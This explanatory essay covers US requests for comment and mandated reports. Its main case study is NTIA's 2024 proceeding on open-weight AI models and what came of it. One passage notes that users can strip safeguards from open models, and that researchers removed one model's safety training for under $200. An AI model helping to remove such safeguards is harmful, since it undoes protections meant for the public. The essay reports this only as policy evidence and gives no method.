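# What requests for comment and mandated reports accomplish in emerging technology governance

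## What requests for comment and mandated reports are

Requests for comment and mandated reports are two ways a government gathers information before deciding what to do. In a request for comment, an agency publishes questions and invites anyone to answer them. A mandated report is one that a legislature or president orders an agency or commission to write, usually by a fixed date. Governments often use these tools when a technology is new, because officials know little about it and existing laws may not fit it. In 2018, for instance, the US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and directed it to review advances in the field and report its findings and recommendations.

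An information-gathering mandate is an order to consult, study or report before making a decision, or instead of making one. Congress issues many of them. In *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, found over 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws of a single two-year Congress (2017 to 2019). The true number is probably higher, since the search relied on keywords and Congress words these orders in many ways.

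### The instruments

US agencies publish several kinds of notice to ask questions without proposing a rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes them by how far an agency has got in its thinking. According to ACUS's *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), agencies generally issue a request for information while still deciding whether to act and, if so, along what general lines. An agency that has one or more tentative options generally issues an advance notice of proposed rulemaking to ask which it should propose. Some agencies call such documents notices of inquiry. "Request for comment" is another name for a request for information. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a law-school text, notes that agencies sometimes seek this early feedback by choice. A statute or a president can also require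 them to seek it.

A proposed rule commits an agency much further than a request for comment does. It is a draft of a binding regulation. The agency publishes the draft and cites the legal authority for it, so that people can object to particular provisions before they take effect.

Susan Dudley, a scholar of regulation who moderated a panel for the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, observed that many other developed countries focus on consulting particular stakeholders while a regulation is being developed, and do not usually seek broad feedback on complete drafts as the US does. A consultation outside the US may therefore resemble an American request for comment more than a proposed rule, even where the government already has a policy in mind.

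The Congressional Research Service divides mandated reports into notifications of a decision, descriptions of what an agency has done, plans for reaching a goal, and studies of a problem. Emerging technologies mostly call for studies, which tend to look ahead to matters that nobody yet understands well and often end in recommendations. The clause that orders a report usually fixes its contents, author, recipient and deadline, and whether the agency must report once or repeatedly. Some clauses let officials act, for example by waiving a sanction, only after they have sent Congress a report. These clauses depend on the report's delivery, whereas a trigger obliges someone to act if the report makes a stated finding.

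| Instrument | Who orders it | What it asks for | Must the agency answer comments? | Can a court review the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comment or information; notice of inquiry | The agency, or a statute or president directing it to ask | Facts and views on whether to act, and how | No general duty | Ordinarily no, since the agency has decided nothing |
| Advance notice of proposed rulemaking | Usually the agency, sometimes a statute | Views on which tentative option to propose | No general duty | Ordinarily only if a final rule follows |
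| Proposed rule | The agency, using power that Congress gave it | Data and arguments on a draft regulation | Yes, if the comments are significant | Yes, once the rule is final |
| Government consultation outside the US | A ministry or regulator, sometimes under a statute | Views on a policy paper or a draft | Depends on the country | Depends on the country; English courts can quash a decision that followed an unfair consultation |
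| Mandated report | A legislature or president | Facts, a plan, an evaluation or recommendations | No general duty, though the agency owes the recipient a report | Ordinarily no, since a report by itself binds nobody |

### The duty to answer, and where it stops

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US agencies make rules. Section 553 (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*) requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule and let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering these submissions, the agency must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Exemptions include general statements of policy and cases where the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure.

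The text of the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to reply to comments in writing. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) recounts how judges added that requirement. From the late 1960s, courts held that an agency that left important objections unanswered had not reasoned properly, and that its rule could be struck down as a result. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and said that the Act itself requires an agency to "consider and respond to significant comments". The Court made the remark in passing and did not explain it, but lower courts have since relied on it without hesitation.

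Significant comments are harder to define. Under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. Levin's example is a land conservancy's comment on a tax regulation about conservation easements. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury had answered the comment too cursorily, while another held that it was too general to need an answer.

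A court can block a rule because the agency did not adequately answer a comment on the proposal, so agencies have good reason to read comments for legal risks. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had designed for 23 states but that, after legal disputes, would have covered only 12. Industry commenters had objected that a plan with reduced coverage would no longer be cost-effective, and the majority thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned response. Four dissenting justices replied that only one comment in a large file had raised the point, and that it had done so ambiguously.

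Agencies have no such reason to answer comments on a bare request for comment. Section 553 grants the right to comment "after notice required by this section", meaning notice of a proposed rule. An agency that only asks questions has not given that notice, so the Act does not require it to respond to the answers. Courts also generally review only final agency actions, and a list of questions is not one. ACUS does advise agencies to explain how early comments influenced a later proposal, but this advice is not binding and applies only "when issuing any proposed rule that follows", so it does not cover an agency that never proposes a rule.

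Some evidence suggests that agencies usually do not reply to comments when they are not required to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, sampled 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010 and examined those that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposed rule. These made up 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of the rest, according to Nextgov's *Are citizens' voices heard in rulemaking?* (2013). Agencies often invited comments on the major ones after publishing them, but they did not usually reply, according to a summary by the Free State Foundation (2013), a think tank. The likely reason is that they did not have to. GAO wanted the White House budget office to encourage replies, but the budget office saw little benefit in it.

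The parallel with requests for comment is imperfect. Those agencies had already issued their rules, and may have ignored the comments because they had made up their minds. A request for comment normally comes much earlier. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies are generally most open to alternatives, and most in need of outside information, before they publish a proposed rule. If that is right, the legal duty to answer comments begins only after the period when they are most likely to influence the rule.

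### From mandate to decision

An agency can start the process on its own, but it usually acts on a mandate. For example, a president's order started the 2024 proceeding on open-weight AI models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download and run. The mandate names the subject, the responsible agency and who receives the report, and it may also specify whom the agency should consult.

The agency then publishes its notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a docket, the public file that holds the notice, the comments and the outcome. The wording of the questions matters because people tend to answer what the agency asked. ACUS recommends detailed questions along with an express invitation to raise other concerns. It also warns that a Federal Register notice may reach only people who were likely to take part anyway, and suggests that agencies seek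 out people who do not follow their work.

The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla 2011), a draft study for ACUS, measured 703 comment periods in notices and proposed rules from twelve days in 2010. The median was 32 days and the mean about 39, well short of the 60 days that presidents had recommended for most regulations. A month-long period favours organisations that already have money for research and an agreed position, because others have little time to get them.

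Next, staff sort the submissions. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how the EPA does this for proposed rules. Staff or hired contractors group form letters, split long comments into pieces, and match each piece to the section of the rule it would change. Specialists in each section then weigh the arguments and draft replies. Contractors may know the rule less well than agency staff and occasionally misread a comment or match it to the wrong section. The agency's lawyers look through the comments for signs that an author plans to sue, and check that the replies would stand up in court.

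Responses to a request for comment need the same sorting, but there is no draft to sort them against, so staff have to arrange them by question or theme. That gives staff more freedom to decide what a comment is about. The lawyers also have much less to worry about. Most proposed rules have drawn a few dozen comments, or a couple of hundred at most, Balla told the Regulatory Transparency Project panel, while the Federal Communications Commission's plan to repeal its net neutrality rules drew more than 20 million. Agencies use software to find identical and nearly identical letters so staff don't have to read each copy.

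If the mandate calls for a report, the agency writes one and sends it to the addressee, such as the president, a congressional committee or the whole legislature. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody keeps a complete inventory of required reports or of those that agencies have submitted, and that some statutes are vague about deadlines. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a report is late or missing. Reports that agencies do submit sometimes omit what the statute required.

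After that, the recipient may propose a law or a rule, adopt a recommendation, order more study, or do nothing. Without a trigger, the process may lawfully end with any of these.

### Why governments order information

The most obvious purpose of mandated reports is to inform legislators. The Congressional Research Service says legislators use them to gather statistics, understand complex or emerging issues, and find ideas for new laws. A report can also make an agency attend to something it would otherwise neglect. These benefits all depend on someone reading the report while there is still time to use it.

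Political scientists have put more weight on supervision. Legislators hand decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may have aims of their own. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) asked how elected politicians with little time to watch such agencies can control them. They treated procedure as a means of control alongside the more familiar method of monitoring officials and then rewarding or punishing them.

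*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why punishing an agency after the fact so often fails. Suppose the House wants a lax limit on pollution, the Senate wants a strict one, the President wants something in between, and they settle on a moderate limit. If the agency then imposes a strict limit, the House will want to restore the bargain, but the Senate will not vote to give up what it wanted from the start. In the article's model, an agency can move policy anywhere among the three parties' preferred positions without a new law reversing it, because at least one of them will prefer the new policy to the old deal, and each can block a bill.

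So politicians do better to constrain the agency in advance. On this account, procedure helps them in two ways. First, it makes the agency depend on information from particular groups, and a legislature can "stack the deck" by choosing procedures that favor the groups it meant to help. Second, it forces the agency to move slowly and in public. Affected groups then notice what is coming and complain to their representatives, who can step in before the policy changes. McCubbins and colleagues call this mechanism a fire alarm. Legislators want the delay and are willing to give things up for it. The article deals with rulemaking, but the alarm should work at least as well for a request for comment, which alerts people before the agency has drafted anything.

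The theory has met serious objections. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (the nickname combines the three surnames), found no evidence of this purpose in the legislative history of the Administrative Procedure Act. He also pointed out that anyone may comment, including groups that fought the original law, and that by the time the legislature hears the alarm, it may have a different majority from the one that made the deal. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested the deck-stacking claim on a reform of the fees paid to doctors by Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. One case cannot settle the question, and Balla did not conclude that Congress lacked influence. Still, the idea that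 open procedures give early warning has held up better than the idea that they reliably favor a law's intended winners.

Asking the public also shows openness. ACUS expects public engagement to make decisions more legitimate and increase support for them. Asimow adds that comment procedures give people a chance to be heard on rules that bind them but are made by unelected officials. Commenters and agencies may see the purpose of comments differently. Reeve Bull, then ACUS's research director but speaking for himself, told the Regulatory Transparency Project panel that the public tends to treat a comment almost as a vote, whereas agencies mostly look for information they lack. This misunderstanding can easily arise with a request for comment, since the agency need not explain afterwards what it did with the answers.

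Finally, a mandate can postpone a dispute. The Congressional Research Service describes reporting requirements as a possible compromise, in which legislators who disagree about giving the executive a new power may grant it on condition that the executive reports on its use. That compromise at least settles who holds the power. A study ordered in place of a decision settles less, so opposing sides may find it easier to accept. Asimow took a harsher view of some of the extra procedures that Congress adds to rulemaking. He thought they were largely concessions to the losing side, who hoped the burden would keep the agency from doing very much.

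A request for comment or a mandated report can affect policy in three ways, whether intended or not. It can change a decision by giving officials information that leads them to act differently. It can entrench the parties consulted by giving a lasting advantage to those who took part early or often. It can also delay a decision. One proceeding can do all three. For example, a company might win a year's postponement, use the year to get a clause rewritten, and still be the first one the agency calls next time.

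## The 2024 US request for comment on open-weight AI models

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on artificial intelligence. Section 4.6 concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. It told the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks and benefits of these models, and to send the president a report with policy recommendations within 270 days, by July 26, 2024. The order did not restrict the release of weights.

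The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and technology policy. NTIA does not regulate AI developers. It could recommend limits on open-weight models, but another agency or Congress would have had to impose them.

Supporters of open weights had been arguing for some time that small firms and researchers should be able to study and adapt advanced models without depending on a large company or sending it their data. Critics replied that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that users can strip out its safeguards. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the proceeding, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

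### Fifty-two questions in thirty days

NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, announced the review in a speech in December 2023, more than two months before the formal notice. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson 2025), a study of the proceeding, reports that Davidson said the recommendations would seek to maximize the value of open-source AI tools while minimizing the harms. So NTIA had publicly taken a mildly favorable position before it requested comment.

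The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, 2024, and comments were due by March 27. Thirty days is close to the median comment period that Balla found for 2010, but NTIA asked nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions. It wanted to know how to define "widely available", how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, what the benefits were, which safeguards worked, and what part government should play. Some questions called for specialist knowledge, such as how long it usually takes for an open model to match a closed one, and whether the amount of computation used in training, which the order relied on as a threshold, would remain a useful measure of risk.

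Commenters did not have to answer every question. Aaronson found that most focused on one or two and that some seemed confused by the material. Databricks, a data and AI company, was one of the few to answer them all.

The order also limited NTIA's study by defining a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA said in the Federal Register notice that it was also interested in models outside this definition, but its report was about models that met it.

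NTIA received 332 comments. It also held two public events and talked to experts.

### Marginal risk as the standard

NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing alternatives. It set three conditions. First, models with public weights had to pose a greater risk than comparable closed models. Second, they had to pose a greater risk than other technologies, such as search engines, and than AI models too small to meet the order's definition. Third, anyone proposing to restrict releases had to show that future models would add substantially to the risk from models already in circulation, because a restriction cannot recall those.

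On this test, an open model that gives out dangerous instructions adds no marginal risk if anyone can find those instructions with a web search. It does add some if closed models reliably refuse the same request and the instructions are hard to find elsewhere.

The test is attractive because it stops a government from singling out open models for dangers they share with other technologies. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

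The test produced few firm findings about the models of mid-2024. NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought open models might not make the problem of political deepfakes much worse, since people could already produce them with closed models.

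Sexual imagery was the clear exception. NTIA found that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent. Users could adapt an open image generator with a small set of pictures and then produce unlimited realistic material, which threatened to overwhelm the police and online platforms. But the models used this way were far too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of these image generators, had 860 million parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have applied to it. Because the order had set that definition before anyone commented, the report's best evidence of harm did little to support restricting the models it covered.

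Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they can say little about future ones. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a developer had released the dangerous model. A standard that requires evidence of added risk could therefore permit the releases it was meant to prevent.

NTIA proposed watching closed models, because the most capable models were usually closed and open ones tended to catch up within months or years. If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability, the government would have that long to decide what to do before an open model acquired it too. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and recommended measuring it.

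### Three options and a plan to monitor

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the release of weights, for instance through bans, export controls, licenses or a requirement to release models in stages. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states. They might also hamper safety research and drive developers abroad, and they would achieve little if other countries kept releasing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

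The second policy was to monitor the technology and build the capacity to respond. This would give the government more time and allow narrower measures later, but it would require public spending and could burden small companies with reporting duties. The third was to accept open models or promote them, perhaps with subsidies. That would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would also leave the government less able to understand the risks or prepare for them.

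NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models because it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also noted that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to answer that question.

Under the plan, the government would first collect evidence by encouraging audits and disclosure, and compelling them where appropriate. It would also fund research and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators to watch. It would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with preset thresholds and tracking the gap between open and closed models. Finally, it could restrict access to some models or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving spam filters.

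An appendix to the NTIA report considers a hypothetical case in which AI helps someone make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much training the person needs, from a doctorate down to none, and how easily they can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Each combination leads to a set of possible responses. If a person with a specialized master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the same person had to go through a heavily regulated supplier, the government would not need to act.

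The grid does not oblige anyone to act, although it resembles a trigger. NTIA offered it as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts who had not yet been appointed. Even in the example, the responsible agency "may or may not decide to recommend" a measure.

The plan also depended on the government being able to track the risks and deal with them well, and NTIA admitted that officials did not yet have the means to do this for many of them. Building that capacity was a large part of NTIA's recommendation, but the agency could not supply the money or the staff. Without them, monitoring open models would differ little from leaving them alone.

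### Who commented

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, examined how NTIA gathered and used the comments. After removing duplicates, she counted 326, slightly fewer than NTIA did.

| Type of commenter | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutes | 25 | 8% |
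| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Most of the individuals who described themselves had a direct stake in the subject, as engineers, computer scientists, artists or teachers, and few people wrote simply as consumers. The large share of individuals among the commenters therefore does not mean that NTIA heard from a cross-section of the public. Eighty-one individuals, about a third, were anonymous, and a few commenters sent tweets or artwork.

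Most commenters favored open models, though many also listed risks. The wider public may have felt differently. Aaronson cites a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know. The poll question included arguments on both sides, among them that someone might use such a model to build biological weapons, and different wording might have changed the results. Still, the gap between commenters and poll respondents is wide enough to show why an agency should not count comments as votes. People who already used open models had a stronger reason to write in than people who felt vaguely uneasy about them.

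Aaronson also faulted NTIA's outreach. Apart from Davidson's speeches, two of which came before the deadline, she found little sign that the agency had tried to reach people outside its usual circle. She acknowledged that NTIA did not have to publish every contact, and that she could not tell how much outreach it had done but had not made public.

### Whether NTIA used the comments

Aaronson's most serious charge is that NTIA ignored the comments it received. She writes that the final report included no details about the public response and "barely referred to the comments". NTIA, however, had said that its findings were based "in large part" on feedback from the comments, the events and its other outreach.

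The report's endnotes contradict the charge as she puts it. Of the first 198, which cover the background and most of the discussion of risks and benefits, 48, or about one in four, cite comments from the docket. Two more cite a response from the federal cybersecurity agency. Many of the 48 quote several comments at length. The note supporting the choice of marginal risk as the standard quotes 17, including comments from Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

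NTIA's staff had plainly read a good number of comments and drawn on them for facts, though a reader could easily get Aaronson's impression because the main text mentions commenters only a handful of times, usually without naming them. For example, the Johns Hopkins center reported that within a month of the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had adapted it using data on viruses that infect humans. NTIA used this to show that other people may undo a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability.

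The 198 endnotes also show whose comments NTIA found useful. They cite about 50 commenters, nearly all of them companies, trade associations, think tanks or advocacy groups. Only four appear under personal names, including one team of academics. Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments but received a tiny share of the citations. Some of the difference must reflect quality, since a think tank can spend a month assembling evidence and many individuals wrote only a few lines. Still, Aaronson's description is about right for most people who commented.

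Her criticism of NTIA's feedback to commenters is better supported. She assessed NTIA against the principles of the International Association for Public Participation, one of which is that an agency should tell participants how their input affected the decision. NTIA did not do this. It published no summary of the comments or account of how opinion divided, and it generally did not explain why it had accepted some proposals and rejected others. A commenter who had urged NTIA to ban the release of advanced weights could learn from the report that the agency disagreed, but not whether anyone had considered their argument.

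In August 2024, Aaronson wrote to the contact named in the notice to ask about this but got no answer. Davidson replied to her promptly in September and arranged for her to talk with his staff, but NTIA then cancelled the conversation.

NTIA failed mainly at replying to commenters, which is a separate matter from using their comments. An agency can do either without the other. NTIA was not proposing a rule, so it had no legal duty to reply, and it acted much as one would expect of an agency in that position.

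### Whether the comments changed the recommendations

NTIA staff could have cited comments to support conclusions they had already reached, so a citation doesn't prove that a comment influenced them. A better test is to compare what commenters wanted with what NTIA recommended. The table does this for five commenters, using the positions that NTIA and Aaronson quote or summarize.

| Commenter | Position | What NTIA recommended |
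|---|---|---|
| Databricks | The benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks, so developers should be free to release even the most advanced weights | No restrictions for now. NTIA would not say whether benefits outweighed risks, and it kept restrictions available |
| GitHub, a platform for sharing code | The evidence of marginal risk does not justify government restrictions | Almost the same, except that NTIA thought the evidence could not rule out future restrictions either |
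| Engine, a policy group for start-ups | Rules should depend on how people use AI, and not on whether a model is open or closed | Partly adopted. NTIA thought that the best measures often lie downstream of the weights, but it still wanted to watch open models in particular |
| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Agencies should assess marginal risk, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI | NTIA adopted the standard and backed research. Its recommendations leave out purchasing |
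| Transformative Futures Institute | Developers can give wide access through an interface that lets them block misuse, without releasing weights | NTIA listed controlled access among possible future restrictions but did not recommend requiring it |

The commenters who opposed immediate restrictions got most of what they wanted. This is weak evidence that they influenced NTIA, because they were asking the government to continue what it was already doing. They were also in the majority, so NTIA would have agreed with most of the comments even if it had ignored them. Databricks and the Transformative Futures Institute were at opposite ends of the debate, and neither fully persuaded NTIA.

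At first, marginal risk seems a better example of NTIA listening to commenters. Seventeen comments supported it, and NTIA built its analysis around it. In a speech on March 21, 2024, Davidson said that the importance of marginal risk was "one thing we have already learned". Aaronson treats this remark as the only sign she found outside the report that NTIA was listening.

But the comment period still had six days to run when Davidson spoke, and the idea of marginal risk predated the proceeding. The Federal Register notice had in effect included the marginal-risk test, without using the term, when it asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and with "other types of software systems and information resources". The notice also cited a December 2023 paper on governing open models by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, and Bommasani then led one of the comments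 urging NTIA to adopt marginal risk. Davidson said in the same speech that he had been encouraged to hear that openness is a matter of degree, which the notice had also stated, citing research from a year earlier.

Both lessons that Davidson credited to the public were already in NTIA's own questions. The comments may have given officials more confidence in the approach, and certainly gave them a long list of supporters to cite, but they probably did not introduce it. The researchers who developed the idea seem to have influenced NTIA mainly through papers that its staff read while drafting the notice.

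The comments were more useful on how much time policymakers have to prepare before open models match closed ones. NTIA had asked how long open models take to catch up, and the answers varied widely. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI, a company, said six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, argued that the gap had shrunk from roughly 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate, and EleutherAI, a research group, said too much depended on funding.

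NTIA wrote that open models would probably match closed ones "within months or years" and recommended that the government track the gap itself. If it had consulted only one of these organizations, it might have settled on a single estimate. The consultation was useful because the disagreement showed officials what they did not know and led to a recommendation. NTIA had picked the topic, so the comments shaped an idea it was already considering.

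NTIA also sometimes disputed the comments it received. OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, told the agency that it had been able to disrupt state-backed hackers only because it controlled access to those models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. NTIA reported this argument, then observed that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. The closed models were also better at the time, which may weaken NTIA's reply, but the agency gave a powerful company a reasoned answer that it did not have to give.

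The comments seem to have improved the report's evidence and made at least one proposal more precise, but there is little sign that they changed the main recommendation.

### What followed

The plan had a willing government for less than six months, and that government published no list of thresholds for open-weight models. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, tested new closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, which fitted NTIA's advice to treat such models as an early warning. But according to the report, the institute had already planned tests of this kind, so they cannot be credited to NTIA's advice.

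In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover open-weight models. This was consistent with NTIA's advice and was the closest the government came to a binding decision on open-weight models. In May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

By then the mandate was gone too, because President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the program that had included the report, though it left the report itself in place.

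The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 after its own consultation, took a more favorable view of open models, treating them as valuable to start-ups, researchers, and businesses and governments with sensitive data. It also argued that American open models had strategic importance because they could become global standards. The plan left the decision to release weights to developers but said that the government should create a supportive environment, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It gave NTIA the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

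In NTIA's terms, the government had moved from the second option to the third. Much of the argument for openness was the same in both documents, but the Action Plan dropped NTIA's advice on thresholds that might one day justify a restriction.

The government did later test some open models. The Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese AI systems, and in September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights. The center compared them with American models on ability, cost, security and political censorship. NTIA had wanted this sort of evidence to help the government decide when to reconsider the release of weights, but the center was comparing the products of rival countries and did not tie its results to any threshold for that decision.

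As of late 2026, the president whom the NTIA report advised has left office, and the executive order that called for the report is no longer in force.

### What would probably have happened anyway

The US government would very likely not have restricted open-weight models in 2024 even without the proceeding. No agency had proposed restrictions, and NTIA lacked the power to impose them. Congress would have had to pass a law, or another department would have had to interpret an existing one broadly. Davidson had spoken well of open-source AI before the notice appeared, and NTIA described its advice as part of a long American tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology. After January 2025, the new administration's preferences would have prevailed whatever NTIA had written.

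The export rule, which exempted open weights, is the strongest case for a larger effect. Officials who worried about China had reason to want controls on both open and closed weights, and anyone in the Commerce Department who opposed controlling open weights could cite the department's own report, which had found the evidence insufficient. The report may have helped secure the exemption. But export law already excluded most published technology and software, so the bureau had a reason to exempt open weights even without the report.

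Another objection is that the proceeding itself prevented restrictions, because officials could tell both sides that the question was under study while NTIA was consulting. That could only have mattered if somebody was ready to restrict open models in early 2024 and held back because of the review. The order suggests otherwise. It asked for advice on open weights but also imposed reporting duties on the developers of the most powerful models, so the White House seems to have been willing to act on questions it had settled and to have been undecided about open weights.

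It is harder to judge what effect the proceeding might have had, because an election brought in a new administration. Had the previous administration stayed in office, it would have had its own plan, a published admission that it lacked the staff to carry out the plan, and a method for deciding when to change course. Agencies could have used all three to request funding, or they could have kept citing the report as proof that they were dealing with the issue.

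## What it means for comments to change a decision

In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA cited dozens of comments and agreed with many of them, but it would probably have made the same recommendation without them. Whether the comments influenced the report depends on what "influence" means, and researchers who study public comments use the word for at least five different things.

| What happened | Evidence it takes | What it leaves open |
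|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement: the agency mentioned or answered a comment | The agency's published explanation | Whether the agency did anything about it |
| Agreement: the agency said it accepted the point | The content of the reply | Whether the decision changed, and whether the agency already held that view |
| Uptake: a comment's request or wording appears in the final decision | The proposal, the comment and the final text, to show that the request or wording is new | Whether the agency got it from somewhere else |
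| Movement: the final text is closer to what a commenter wanted | Both texts, and a record of what the commenter wanted | Whether the comment caused the movement |
| A changed decision: the agency would have decided differently without the comment | A comparison with what the agency would otherwise have done, using dated internal drafts, officials' testimony or similar decisions that drew no such comment | Little, if the comparison is fair |

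A commenter can get one of these without the others. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026. One of its clearest cases of uptake concerns a block of restricted airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration had proposed allowing the block to be active on any weekday between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., with a week's notice. A commenter wrote that it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, for two hours at a time, so a temporary flight restriction would suit it better. The final rule limited activation to 36 days a year.

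The number is in the final rule but was not in the proposed text, so this counts as uptake. The rule also moved some way toward what the commenter wanted, though it did not adopt the different kind of restriction the commenter had asked for. Since the comment was describing how the airspace would be used, the figure probably came from the government originally. The FAA might have set the same limit if nobody had commented.

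### Citations and replies

Agencies cite comments in their written explanations of final rules, so acknowledgement is easy to count, but it is a poor sign that a rule changed. *Hearing, not heeding* (Love, 2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and checked whether agencies' citations of comments came with changes to the binding text. About two-thirds of the citations did not, according to a summary in *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026).

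*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports Love's explanation that agencies cite comments to protect a rule in court while keeping the policy they want. This fits agencies' legal duty to answer significant comments on a proposed rule. But an agency may cite a comment that praised the proposal, or an objection that it considered and had good reason to reject. The text would not change in either case, so agencies did not necessarily brush aside two-thirds of the points they cited.

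In *When Will They Listen?*, a study for the Mercatus Center, Rutgers University professor Stuart Shapiro examined how seven agencies replied to comments on 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. He divided the comments into 708 separate issues and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of them. Agencies agreed with 54 percent of requests to clarify the language but only 38 percent of requests to change the substance. Whether one commenter or several had raised an issue made no difference to the outcome, although agencies wrote longer replies when several had.

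Legal objections fared worst, as agencies gave them the longest replies but agreed with just 14 percent. A long reply may therefore reflect the agency's lawyers' worries about a comment and be a poor indication of whether the comment persuaded anyone.

Even the 42 percent may overstate how often comments changed what agencies decided. Shapiro notes that agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can give some of it up and look responsive. An agency could then reply to commenters who objected to the excess, agree with them and revise the text, yet still adopt the rule it had planned. Twelve prominent rules are also a small sample, and agencies may behave differently on rules that get less attention.

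Spangher and colleagues had far more material. Their findings rest mainly on about 8.3 million usable comments to agencies other than the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The full set has 42.3 million comments, but 30.6 million of them went to the FCC, and the project has not yet matched those to the FCC's rules. The researchers used language models to break each comment into separate claims and to find the agency's reply.

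The researchers could link only about 18 percent of all comments to an agency reply. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of those comments, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. The software classed the remaining replies as bare acknowledgements, unclear or not relevant. The rate of agreement is lower than Shapiro's partly because Shapiro counted issues, each of which several people may raise, and included simple requests for clearer language.

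### Wording that reaches the rule

To measure uptake, Spangher and colleagues split proposed and final rules into provisions, each a single requirement, permission, condition or exception. They sampled 1,000 cases in which a comment concerned a provision that the agency had changed. In 800 cases the agency had modified a proposed provision, and in 200 it had added a new one. They used a language model to compare the texts and classify whether the agency had used the commenter's wording.

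For modified provisions, agencies used a comment's wording directly in 10.8 percent of cases and addressed its concern in their own words in another 11.8 percent. For added provisions, the rates were 26 and 32 percent. In the remaining cases, the comment and the provision only shared a topic, or the agency had rejected the suggestion.

The difference between modified and added provisions makes sense, because an agency that adds a provision needs new language for it, and the people who asked for it may have supplied some. For example, an Agriculture Department proposal on animal welfare did not require a stimulating environment for birds. A commenter argued that humane care required one, and the final rule added that requirement.

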